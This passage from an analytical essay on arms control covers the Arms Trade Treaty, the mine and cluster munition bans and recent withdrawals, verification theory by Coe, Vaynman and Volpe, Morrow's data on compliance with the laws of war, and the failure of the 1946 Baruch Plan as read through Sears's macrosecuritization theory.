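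Governments later regulated the trade through the Arms Trade Treaty. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty in March 2013, so its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty covers exports of weapons ranging from rifles to battle tanks and combat aircraft. It forbids an export if, for example, the exporter knows that the buyer will use the weapons for war crimes. The political scientist Denise Garcia considers the treaty a success for the effort to reduce human suffering, and notes that it entered into force faster than any earlier arms control treaty.

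Anna Stavrianakis, in *Legitimizing liberal militarism* (2016), is closer to Cooper. She argues that the treaty legitimizes liberal states' own wars and helps shield American and British arms transfers from scrutiny. *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world* points out that the rules don't cover weapons that governments buy at home or that civilians own. The treaty does weaken one part of Cooper's argument, because by 2013 campaigners had brought major weapons back into an international debate about humanitarian harm, though this doesn't show that the treaty has reduced many exports.

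### What changed after the bans

Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty had to destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though many have needed extensions for clearance. The campaign's monitors recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and about nine in 2013, the lowest level until then. By 2024 the figure was about 17, after wars in Syria, Yemen, Myanmar and Ukraine. Clearance work and the end of several civil wars probably explain much of the earlier fall, and only part of the clearance can be credited to the treaty.

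The parties to the cluster munitions convention finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023, having scrapped nearly 1.5 million munitions containing some 179 million bomblets. But monitors counted 1,172 cluster munition casualties in 2022, more than in any earlier year of their records, and over 900 of them were in Ukraine.

American practice offers mixed support for Petrova's view that the bans restrained the United States. American forces had dropped many cluster bombs in Afghanistan and Iraq, but after the convention's adoption the only well-documented American use was a strike in Yemen in December 2009. From July 2023, however, the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, and in late 2024 it also sent anti-personnel mines. The stigma did not prevent these transfers, but it obliged officials to justify them. In both cases they said that Ukraine needed the weapons against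 a larger invading army and had promised to limit the risk to civilians.

### Russia and the return of the mine

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland's government announced the same intention two weeks later. No country had left the treaty before. The Finnish parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, and the Lithuanian parliament by 107 to none. The withdrawals took effect in December 2025 for the three Baltic states, in January 2026 for Finland and in February 2026 for Poland.

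These decisions fit securitization theory much better than the original ban does. Ministers named a threat to the survival of the state, asked for a measure they had previously ruled out, and obtained consent from the audience with the power to grant it. They promised to use mines responsibly and in line with humanitarian law, so they still accepted that mines endanger civilians, but they now saw Russia as the greater danger and mines as protection against it.

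The burden of proof also shifted back. In the 1990s generals had to explain why they needed mines, but in 2025 opponents of withdrawal had to explain how a small country could hold a long border without them. Campaigners had never fully addressed this question, because they had concentrated on what mines did to civilians and had won over most of Europe when few governments expected to be invaded. Governments that did worry about invasion had been slow to agree. Finland and Poland joined the mine ban treaty only in 2012, and they, like Estonia and Latvia, never joined the convention on cluster munitions.

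Fear of Russia only partly explains the change, because officers had also revised their opinion of mines after dense Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023. A realist could say that the ban gave way because mines had become useful again, as the theory predicts. But the threat did not determine the choice by itself. Norway also borders Russia and had seen the same war, yet in 2025 it decided to stay in the treaty. Its short border in the far north makes that decision easier. Norway had also hosted the final negotiations in 1997 and led the campaign against cluster munitions, so leaving would have meant repudiating its own diplomacy.

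The rule against leaving the treaty during a war may have hastened the departures, because it gives a government that expects an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine had missed that chance and instead claimed to suspend the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. If other parties tolerate that claim, the ban will lose much of its force in wartime, when the rule was meant to keep states bound by it.

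## How much do verification and the support of great powers matter?

Finland and the Baltic states gave up anti-personnel mines under a treaty that Russia, the neighbour they feared, never joined. A ban can also fail because a member cheats, as the Soviet Union did after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The obvious remedies are to bring in the great powers and to send inspectors, but both have drawbacks that governments often refuse to accept.

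### Why inspections can be dangerous

Two rivals could save money by agreeing to stay at the same relative strength with fewer weapons, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a government can always dispel this fear by letting inspectors look wherever they like. However, inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn what else is there and how to attack it. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learnt than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

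In their model, state B could arm in secret and state A tries to find out. In each period a secret programme costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and so the most that A can offer B for complying. A detects an unfinished programme with probability τ. Leaving out a small discount for the future, B complies if

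[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, and the left side is its expected loss. B loses S if the programme succeeds and becomes visible, or if A detects it before it is finished. The inequality sets a minimum level of detection, τ_min.

Security limits how high the detection rate τ can be. A could use the inspections to attack B or to arm more effectively against it, and its return from doing so, R_A(τ), rises as inspectors see more. B could expel the inspectors and arm openly, for a return of R_B. An agreement can satisfy both states only if R_A(τ) + R_B ≤ V, where V is the total value they have to divide. The highest τ that meets this condition is τ_max, so an agreement with inspections is possible only if τ_min ≤ τ_max. If spies and satellites already give A a detection rate of τ_min, the states don't need inspectors.

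Some invented numbers illustrate the two conditions. Suppose λ is 0.2, G is 40, k is 1 and S is 10. B's expected gain from cheating is then 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7. If satellites alone would detect the programme 40% of the time, the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) × 10 = 5.2, so B cheats. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 75%, the expected loss is 8 and B complies. The minimum chance of detection needed is 62.5%, where the expected gain and loss are equal.

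For simplicity, this example counts B's exposure to attack as a single loss that it takes when it lets the inspectors in. If that loss is 4, B accepts, because the agreement is worth 10 to it. If inspectors can reach the 62.5% needed to deter cheating only by entering bases whose secrets are worth 12, B refuses. It might accept a lighter inspection, but that would not stop it from cheating.

In the model, the two states could always reach an agreement if inspections exposed nothing except cheating, however valuable the weapon. This challenges the realist claim that states ban only useless weapons. Military value matters because it raises the level of detection that A needs. The model also assumes that A acts on what it detects. NIPP (2026), an American policy institute sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government seldom does so, because officials want to protect the negotiating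 process.

Coe and Vaynman also think that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none. This complicates Schelling's point that "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas", since a complete ban makes a breach on the battlefield easier to recognise but also makes a hidden stockpile more valuable.

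### Saddam's palaces, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to the regime's fear of being overthrown. The United States was supporting plots against Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which was in charge of concealing the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also guarded him. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons, which helped their case for war.

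Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one. Land and air forces were harder to watch because conscripts could quickly become soldiers and aircraft factories could switch to bombers. Britain resisted French calls for inspections, partly because they would have revealed how little it had in its stores. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers worried that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to help defend it.

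The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence.

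These three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the arms races the trade-off caused. Politics may also explain the missile case, because relations between the superpowers were improving just as both sides decided that inspections were less dangerous. In the terms of securitization theory, a government that treats a rival as a threat to its survival will probably demand stricter inspections of the rival and fear inspections of its own bases more.

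### Which technologies allow agreement?

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so the label "dual-use" is a poor guide to how hard a weapon is to control. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two variables instead. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how far military and civilian development overlap, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which tends to increase as it gets cheaper. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and they see more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely used.

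Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, making 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles. Two cases, including long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreement possible with outside monitoring or restricted inspections. Sixteen cases, including warships and aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreement possible if states accept close inspection of a narrow activity. Six cases, including nuclear and chemical technology | Agreement very unlikely. Five cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970 |

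Nuclear plants illustrate why it matters how much an inspection reveals about the rest of a country's military. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need close access. But that access reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft, and many governments have accepted it.

Space weapons became harder to distinguish from other spacecraft as the technology developed. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what Soviet ones were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections might disclose too much. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and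 1989 failed.

The superpowers were able to limit long-range missiles in the 1970s after failing to freeze them in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe instead emphasise that the Soviet Union had begun to put military missiles in silos, while civilian rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. Both changes probably helped, since better satellite images would be of little use if military and civilian rockets looked the same.

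The two variables miss some of what makes a ban hard to check. Vaynman and Volpe class laser weapons as easy to distinguish from civilian lasers, but the 1995 protocol has to separate lasers that blind from lasers that dazzle, and both are military. The biological convention is the only agreement in their worst category. They count it as support for their theory because states could not verify it, which is fair given the Soviet programme. But states adopted it anyway, so the theory is better at predicting which bans states can verify than which bans they will adopt.

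Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the same category, and suggest limiting what states do with it rather than what they possess. Other proposals would monitor computing hardware, which inspectors can see.

### Consensus or majority

The voting rule in a negotiation affects which states take part and what the text requires. Any government can block a decision under consensus, the rule used in the CCW, so a great power risks little by attending. The text tends to require no more than the most reluctant government will accept. The 1996 rules on mines are an example, but they bind the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, none of which joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The CCW's 2026 decision on autonomous weapons was also subject to consensus.

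When negotiators can adopt a treaty by majority vote, no single state can veto the text, which is how the mine ban avoided the exceptions the United States wanted. But a vote affects only the text, because a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty sought consensus first and turned to a vote only when that failed.

Great powers can also help a treaty in ways its other supporters cannot, such as by providing intelligence and pressuring reluctant states. According to research cited by Vaynman and Volpe, the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to create the Non-Proliferation Treaty and coerced other governments into joining. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, an article in The Journal of Conflict Resolution on democratic third parties and civilian targeting, argues that armies are more likely to spare civilians if they expect outside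 states to punish attacks on them. But great powers usually want rules that suit them. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their own dominance.

How much the absence of great powers weakens a ban depends on who uses the weapon and where. Many of the countries where mines injured the most people in the 1990s joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so clearing their minefields and destroying their stocks was worthwhile even though the United States and Russia did not join. When a few great powers own nearly all the weapons, a treaty without them cannot remove many, and its effect depends on whether it can influence governments that refused to sign.

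### Can a ban influence states outside it?

Stigma is one way a ban might influence a great power that has not joined it, and American restraint over mines may be an example. But this stigma is weaker than a taboo, because the formal policy has depended so much on who is president. President Obama limited the use of anti-personnel mines to Korea in 2014, President Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022 before sending mines to Ukraine in 2024.

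Finance and production offer more tangible evidence. Belgium banned investment in makers of cluster munitions in 2007, and other countries later adopted similar rules. When Textron stopped making its cluster bomb, it cited falling orders as well as the political difficulty of getting foreign sales approved, so the stigma was probably not the only reason.

Alliances can strengthen or weaken a ban's influence. The United States removed its cluster munitions from Norway and Britain after those countries joined the convention. But its exception for joint operations limits this influence, and in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine through Germany, a party to the convention.

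Russia's heavy use of both mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine is the clearest evidence against such influence. Russia has few allies among the treaties' main supporters, and its arms makers depend little on Western investors. Pressure from allies and investors seems to work best on governments that need the cooperation of states that have joined the ban, and better in peacetime than in a major war.

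### What the statistics show

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, has tested whether treaties restrain armies in war. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes the dataset, in which each case is one state's conduct towards one enemy, in one war and on one issue, such as Japan's treatment of American prisoners in the Second World War. The data cover nine issues, including gas and germ weapons, prisoners, civilians and aerial bombing. They include all wars between states from 1899 to 1991, according to *Gaming the Laws of War*, the New Rambler Review's review of Morrow's later book.

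Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, sorts 947 cases into four levels of compliance, based on how serious and frequent the violations were. He finds full compliance in 41%, high compliance in 32%, low compliance in 21% and non-compliance in 6%. The two sides in a war usually had similar records, no more than one level apart in over 90% of the paired cases.

In a simple comparison, states that had ratified the relevant treaty complied about as well as states that had not. But armies comply much better on some issues than on others, and no treaty on aerial bombing was in force to ratify. Morrow therefore used a statistical model for ranked outcomes that also accounted for the issue, the type of government, relative power and the intensity of the war. Because each side's conduct affects the other's, he applied a standard correction for this mutual influence.

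With these adjustments, states responded 28 to 162% more strongly to each other's violations when both had ratified than when only one or neither had, and full compliance was somewhat more common. Morrow argues that each side knows from a treaty what the other has accepted, and the threat of retaliation gives both a reason to comply. The same mechanism can make restraint collapse once one side commits serious violations.

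Democracies that had ratified complied more than those that had not, which had the worst record of any group. Bombing campaigns by the United States and other democracies explain about a third of the gap between these two groups. Ratification made little difference to how other governments behaved unless both sides had ratified. Morrow doubts that moral restraint explains this pattern, because it should also have restrained democracies that had not ratified.

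The issue being regulated affected compliance about as much as reciprocity did between states that had both ratified. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians, a difference of roughly one level. Morrow points out that soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders supply it, whereas any armed soldier can shoot a civilian. When individual soldiers break the rules, the other side finds it hard to tell whether their government has abandoned those rules, and retaliation can then escalate. This favours bans on weapons that commanders control. But the data make the gas bans look more successful than they were, because Morrow assumed that every state could have made such weapons and counted their absence as compliance.

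If Morrow is right about reciprocity, a great power's absence also weakens a ban for the states that join. Because Russia had not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, Finland could not accuse it of breaking a shared promise if it laid mines, and the treaty barred Finland from responding in kind. Under the gas bans, by contrast, many states had reserved the right to retaliate.

### Do treaties change states or only sort them?

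States choose which treaties to join, so a treaty's effect is hard to measure. Suppose that 50 states do not want to use a weapon and all join a ban, while 50 others want it and stay out. Every member complies and many outsiders use the weapon, yet the ban has changed nobody's behaviour. Jana von Stein asked in 2005 whether treaties constrain states or merely screen them. Self-selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. If states join because they expect a war and hope the treaty will protect them, their record may look poor even though it would have been worse without the treaty.

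Morrow's correction accounts for how enemies react to each other, but not for why they ratified. In an earlier article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), he treats ratification by a democracy as a signal that it intends to comply, which is partly a screening explanation. His result on joint ratification is harder to explain that way, because a state's intention to comply should not depend on whether its enemy has ratified. But pairs of states that both ratify may also resemble each other in ways the data don't cover.

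Researchers cannot assign treaties to states at random, so they have to rely partly on the history of particular decisions. Britain's decision to give up the M85 bomblet is more informative about a treaty's effect than the signature of a country that never owned cluster munitions, because British officials had wanted to keep the weapon.

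## Why did the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control fail?

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to dispose of them if all states accepted international control of atomic energy. Its representative told the United Nations that the choice was between world peace and world destruction. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb three years later. Few proposals to ban a weapon have had such a powerful sponsor or such an explicit warning that survival was at stake, so the case is a good test of what securitization can achieve.

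### The scientists' plan

Scientists began warning of the dangers before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about international control before an arms race started. In 1945 two American scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, pressed their government to plan for international control, and the secretary of war convened a committee that May, three months before Hiroshima. According to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu, 1972), most of the principles that President Harry Truman announced in October came from this committee. They included the judgements that no nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons for long, that no adequate defence against them was in sight, and that the first steps in making nuclear fuel were the same for peaceful and military purposes.

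Diplomats moved quickly at first. The United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission in November 1945, the Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the commission in January 1946 without a dissenting vote. The agreement included two terms that later caused trouble. The Soviet Union insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto, and in exchange it accepted the American demand that control take effect in stages.

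Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the committee that prepared the American position. The committee took technical advice from a board led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority. The board included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 argued that inspection alone would not work, because inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with its nuclear fuel. The board wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Anyone else who ran such a plant would be in violation, whatever their purpose. Governments could still operate less dangerous reactors with "denatured" fuel, which the board thought would be hard to turn into a weapon.

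This design eased the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors would have needed to see less of each country. But it asked governments to hand over part of an industry, which they also rarely do. The design also rested partly on a technical mistake about denaturing, which Wu noted 25 years later nobody had yet shown to work in practice.

The board thought of its plan as a warning system. If a government seized a plant on its territory, it would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, and other countries could use that year to go to war against it with conventional weapons. The report did not mention punishment. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the board deliberately left it out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

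### What Baruch added

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the plan. Baruch thought a warning system offered too little security because it might give only three months' warning. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, with no veto to protect them. Truman approved these terms even though Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed sanctions, and General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable.

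Baruch presented the plan in a speech on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license and inspect the rest. The treaty would list violations, such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the authority's plants. Once the system was working effectively and the penalties were in place, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones.

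Baruch's speech was an almost pure macrosecuritizing move. Its referent object was humanity, and he told the delegates that they represented the peoples of the world as well as their governments. He also insisted on urgency: "To delay may be to die." He asked for measures that were extraordinary by the standards of diplomacy, since states would have given up ownership of an industry and, on this one subject, the veto.

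Baruch's demand on the veto reversed American policy. During the drafting of the United Nations Charter, the United States had supported the veto because it would not let an international body order American troops into action without its consent. Baruch now asked the Soviet Union to accept a rule that could let a majority of the Security Council authorise war against it, and the United States had many more friends on the Council than the Soviet Union did.

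### The veto and the order of disarmament

Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would ban the production and use of atomic bombs and require states to destroy existing ones within three months. Committees would meanwhile discuss how to check compliance and what sanctions to apply. He rejected any weakening of the veto.

The two governments also disagreed about who should take the first risk. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anybody could check whether other countries were making them. Soviet negotiators admitted that nothing guaranteed that a second agreement, on control, would follow. The United States Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and Bush argued that without the bomb his country would be weaker than the Soviet Union, which had kept its large armies.

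Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign inspectors and managers while the United States still had its bombs. The Americans never said when this period would end. If the system broke down halfway, the United States would still have the plants and the experience of running them. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which Soviet officials could also read, had pointed out this advantage to reassure American readers.

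Soviet policy on inspection shifted during the year. In July Gromyko said that inspection was incompatible with state sovereignty. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces what followed through documents from Stalin's papers. In October Dmitry Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the delegation's position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Gromyko accepted in December that inspectors could make some decisions by majority vote. But the Soviet Union would agree only to periodic inspections of declared plants, and it proposed little for finding secret ones.

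On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The disagreement went beyond the veto over punishments, which Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, a report for the *New York Herald Tribune*, described as the only major point of dispute. Gromyko later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and in 1947 the two sides could not agree on what it meant to destroy a bomb. The talks continued without result until November 1949, a few weeks after the world learned of the first Soviet test.

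### Sears's theory

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, made these talks one of three detailed case studies in his doctoral dissertation, alongside the Biological Weapons Convention and artificial intelligence. His abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, attributes macrosecuritization failure, in which states do too little about a threat to humanity, to rivalry among the great powers. The outcome depends on these powers because no world government can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf and act on it. They may reach a consensus if the view that a technology threatens humanity prevails, but each puts its own power first if the competing view prevails, that a rival threatens the nation (national securitization).

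Sears names three conditions that affect which account prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence domestic groups on each side have over their audiences, and what political leaders believe about the threat. In 1946 all three favoured national securitization. The war had overturned the distribution of power, and everyone expected the American monopoly to be temporary. The scientists lost influence when the members of Lilienthal's board declined to continue under Baruch. One of Baruch's advisers had complained that scientists were too inflexible for politics. In July, Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

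Conditions were better when Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, especially because the superpower balance was more stable. That contrast fits Sears's theory, but Nixon's decision also fits the simpler explanation that the United States did not need these weapons.

Sears compared ten cases. Belfield's (2023) tribute to him, *Nathan Sears*, names eight and divides them by whether the great powers agreed that the threat was existential and required extraordinary action. A ninth, the protection of the ozone layer, is another partial success. The right-hand column of the table, which is not part of Sears's theory, shows roughly what the great powers would have had to give up to act.

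| Case | Great powers agreed? | What it asked of them |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | No | Giving up the bomb, or the plan to build one |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | A promise to negotiate; they kept their arsenals |
| Biological weapons | Yes | A weapon that the United States thought superfluous and the Soviet Union secretly kept |
| Nuclear winter (smoke from burning cities blocking sunlight) | Yes | Smaller arsenals, still with thousands of warheads |
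| Ozone layer | Yes | Replacing a group of industrial chemicals |
| Climate change | No | Replacing most of their energy supply |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | No | All their nuclear weapons |
| Artificial intelligence | No | Restraint in a technology they compete to lead |
| Loss of biodiversity | No | Large changes in farming, fishing and land use |

The successes are partial because the great powers accepted that the danger was real but took only limited measures against it. For example, they stopped most other countries from getting nuclear weapons but left the existing arsenals in place. The successes also required the great powers to give up little. Because consensus and small sacrifices occur together in nearly every case, comparing these cases cannot show that the account of the threat made the difference.

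Belfield questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, given the secret Soviet programme. He also suggests that Sears overlooked a success, the superpowers' agreement to limit defences against ballistic missiles.

Like other securitization research, the theory risks being circular, because it comes close to claiming that the great powers act when they agree to act. For 1946, at least, there is some separate evidence of what leaders believed before they decided.

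### Did national securitization cause the failure?

Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. American mistrust also came early. In October 1945 Truman assured Congress that the coming talks would not disclose how to make a bomb, and Acheson's committee later insisted that international control be introduced in stages to protect the American lead. Both governments had therefore begun to treat the bomb as a matter of national security before anyone presented a detailed plan to the United Nations on humanity's behalf. This order of events suggests that the national framing was more a result of the rivalry than a cause of it.

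Sears could reply that the important contest took place earlier, inside each government. The contest in Washington ended in a compromise: the United States offered to give up the bomb, but only after everyone else had submitted to control. There is little sign of a similar contest in Moscow. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, a later article that builds on Sears's work, concludes that Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

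The framing probably did affect the terms of the American offer. Lilienthal's board wanted to leave out the stages because they implied distrust of other nations, and added them only because Acheson's committee insisted. Baruch, who thought mainly about cheating, added the punishments. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department, argued that the quarrel over the veto let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". He thought the Soviet offer of majority decisions on inspection could have moved the argument to the powers of the new authority, a less sensitive subject, but the Americans did not explore the offer. Wu likewise criticises American officials for designing an effective system without asking what the Soviet Union could accept.

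A more flexible American position would still have left the disputes over ownership, inspection and the order of disarmament unresolved. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that Stalin, who expected to have his own bomb, would not have accepted any plan that limited Soviet sovereignty. Forty years after the negotiations, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko had reasons to describe the failure as inevitable, since he had defended the Soviet position in 1946. Stalin's messages to Molotov mostly concern negotiating tactics and do not reveal what he would have accepted. Still, the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb is hard to reconcile with a willingness to give it up.

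American politics also limited what the United States could offer. In July 1946 Congress passed a law that forbade sharing information on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective safeguards existed. The Senate was very unlikely to approve a treaty that required the United States to destroy its bombs first. Therefore, probably no way of presenting the plan would have made it acceptable to both governments.

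A weaker agreement, such as an uninspected ban on use, would have been easier to negotiate. Baruch dismissed "simple renunciation" as a method that had already failed. That was a little unfair, because the Geneva Protocol was such a ban and armies had mostly refrained from using gas in the Second World War. But they had been able to do without gas, while the United States was coming to depend on the threat of atomic bombing to offset the Soviet army.

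Alarm about the bomb could also have encouraged other countries to build one. In his speech, Baruch called it "the absolute weapon" and spoke of how hard it was to give up "winning weapons". Stalin had already decided after Hiroshima to build a bomb, so the speech cannot have caused his decision, but it gave him no reason to reverse it.

### Why the bomb stayed

The United States and Russia made deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals in the 1990s, but neither disarmed completely, even though the Cold War was over. This suggests that rivalry was not the only obstacle to abolition. Two recent explanations account for the persistence of these arsenals better than Sears's theory does.

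*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026) begins with the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people do not yet agree on how dangerous it is. By the time they do, armies, industries and alliances have organised around it. In 1946 doubts about the danger were reasonable because the United States had only a handful of bombs, which could destroy cities but not civilization. By the time hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles arrived, both superpowers had built their defence policies on nuclear weapons.

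The article also argues that today's leaders and voters get most of the benefit of nuclear weapons, while most of the expected harm falls on other countries and later generations. Many people believe that the weapons make major wars less frequent but would lead to a far worse war if deterrence failed. If, for illustration, deterrence had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, a president serving four years would face a risk of about 4 per cent, but the risk over a century would be about 63 per cent. Each generation can make the same calculation, so each may keep the weapons until the war happens. Surveys fit this account fairly well. Many Americans and Russians have thought that a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few have named it among their country's biggest problems, apparently because it seemed distant and beyond their control.

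This argument explains why governments keep nuclear weapons better than it explains why the talks broke down. Truman and Stalin could distrust each other without thinking about later generations. The argument also holds only if deterrence prevents wars, or at least if people believe it does.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer a more philosophical explanation. They argue that modern politics assumes history will continue indefinitely, and that the system of sovereign states depends on this assumption. A warning that a weapon could end humanity contradicts the assumption and therefore challenges the system itself. Policymakers within that system tend to "eternalize" the threat, or treat it as a permanent condition that humanity can live with. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this tendency in the atomic talks of the 1940s and in the climate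 negotiations of 1987–1992.

The record of the talks gives them some support. In 1948 the commission's majority saw no alternative to states sharing some of their sovereignty, and the Soviet Union had objected to the plan for that reason. But officials who objected to the loss of sovereignty may only have feared what a rival would do with it. Their statements don't make clear whether they thought humanity could live with the bomb forever or were just putting off the question. "Eternalizing" better describes the later decades, when governments wrote deterrence into their long-term plans. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, makes a related point about "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of itself. On this view, nuclear powers are reluctant to disarm partly because they are attached to the familiar routines of deterrence.

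### Who speaks for humanity?

Sears wanted governments to adopt "existential security", a policy framework that puts the survival of humanity first. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, point out that this proposal is itself a securitizing move. They worry that treating "humanity" as one endangered group hides large differences in who creates the danger and who is most exposed to it. In their view, the states that already dominate are also best placed to decide what humanity's interest is. The result could be "the practices of a global security elite" acting within the existing hierarchy of states.

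They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and close, from a risk, which may be remote and uncertain. Emergency measures can stop once a threat has gone, but measures against a risk have no obvious end because some possibility of disaster always remains. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads towards global surveillance. Sears shared part of this concern. In a message that Belfield quotes, he asked who defines humanity "and for what ends", and admitted that his own work had glossed over differences between communities.

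Molotov made a cruder version of the same criticism in October 1946, when he called the Baruch Plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. The criticism had some basis, since the United States wrote the plan, would have kept its bombs longest, and could expect a majority in most votes. Ten governments, including those of Mexico, Brazil and Egypt, nevertheless supported it, although Wu suspects this partly reflected American influence. The plan would also have required the United States to give up its most powerful weapon eventually. It could have served both humanity and American power, but the Soviet Union had no guarantee that the United States would give up its advantage once control was in place.

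## What can treaties against nuclear weapons and nuclear tests achieve?

The Baruch Plan would have eliminated nuclear weapons through a single agreement. After it failed, governments negotiated narrower treaties on who may have nuclear weapons and whether anyone may test them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans the weapons outright, but only states without nuclear weapons wrote it or have joined it.

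### The campaign for a nuclear weapons convention

In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion. The UN General Assembly then called for a nuclear weapons convention, which would require the nuclear powers to destroy their arsenals under inspection. No government offered a draft, so experts from several campaigning organisations wrote one, and Costa Rica had it circulated at the UN in 1997.

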